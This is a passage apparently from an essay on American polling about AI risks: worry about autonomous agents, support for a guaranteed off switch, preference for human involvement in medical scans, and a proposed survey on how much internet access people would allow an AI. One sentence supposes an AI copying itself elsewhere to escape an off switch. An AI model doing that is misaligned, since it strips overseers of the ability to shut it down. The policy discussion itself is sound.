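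It may also matter whether people imagine a human or an AI behind the hacking. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Isolating an AI helps more with autonomous agents, because a criminal can still ask an isolated AI for a plan and carry it out himself.

In an AIPI poll, 86% of likely voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The question didn't mention any drawbacks or say how the switch would work, which made it easy to agree. It also didn't mention internet access, although an off switch depends heavily on it, because a switch would be little use against an AI that had already copied itself elsewhere. Many of the 86% might support limits on access if they knew this, but they might change their minds after hearing the drawbacks of those limits.

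In medicine, people seem willing to accept a slower process to keep humans involved. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 81% of respondents said they would want a combination of AI and a human to read medical scans even if the AI were proven more accurate than a human, while 3% wanted the AI alone. An isolated AI whose suggestions pass through doctors would fit that preference, although people might find a year's delay less acceptable than a second opinion on a scan.

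A pollster could test this with the example of the rare-disease patient. One random group would read that the doctor's AI searches stored pages, a second that it also writes to hospitals and fills in forms, and a third that it runs its own code on an open network. Each group would learn how much sooner the patient might get a treatment than with an isolated AI, and then say whether they would allow the connection. The answers would show at which level of access support drops, though public support wouldn't make any level safer. The pollster should also ask people outside the United States, because a superhuman AI on the internet would affect everyone and all the polls above covered only Americans.
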